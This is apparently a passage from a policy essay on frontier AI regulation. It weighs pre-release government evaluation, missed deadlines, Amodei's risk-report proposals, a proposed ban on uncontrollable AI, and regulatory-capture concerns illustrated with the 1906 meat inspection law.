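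How well a power to block releases works depends on what happens when tests are late or unclear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a different federal proposal, which would require a government centre to evaluate models before release. The centre couldn't block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If six models arrived when the centre had staff to evaluate four, two could be released without a completed evaluation. Keeping each model off the market until it passed would prevent this, but delays at the agency would then be very expensive for developers.

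Mowshowitz supports Amodei's proposals on risk reports and testing but doubts that they would be effective. He doesn't know how to specify a risk report that would be hard for an uncooperative company to game. Other critics want a ban. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to prohibit AI too powerful for humans to control, while Amodei still considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable.

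The opposite objection is that strict rules would protect the largest developers from competition. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), an opinion piece published before the November proposals, compares AI regulation with the American meat inspection law of 1906. The big meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them sell to Europe. In 1906 they got the government to keep paying for the inspectors, while smaller competitors had to meet the same requirements. A $5 million AI audit would be 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.01% for one that takes in $50 billion.

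Amodei's company would probably benefit from such an advantage, which is a reason to examine the details of his proposal but not to reject outside testing, since an inspection can protect both the public and the firms that can afford it. Legislators can also exempt small companies, as Illinois does for its audits. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* covers a June proposal from Anthropic that also has size thresholds.

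Exempting companies with low revenue would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. A capability threshold would cover that company, but someone would first have to test the model to find out whether the law required testing.
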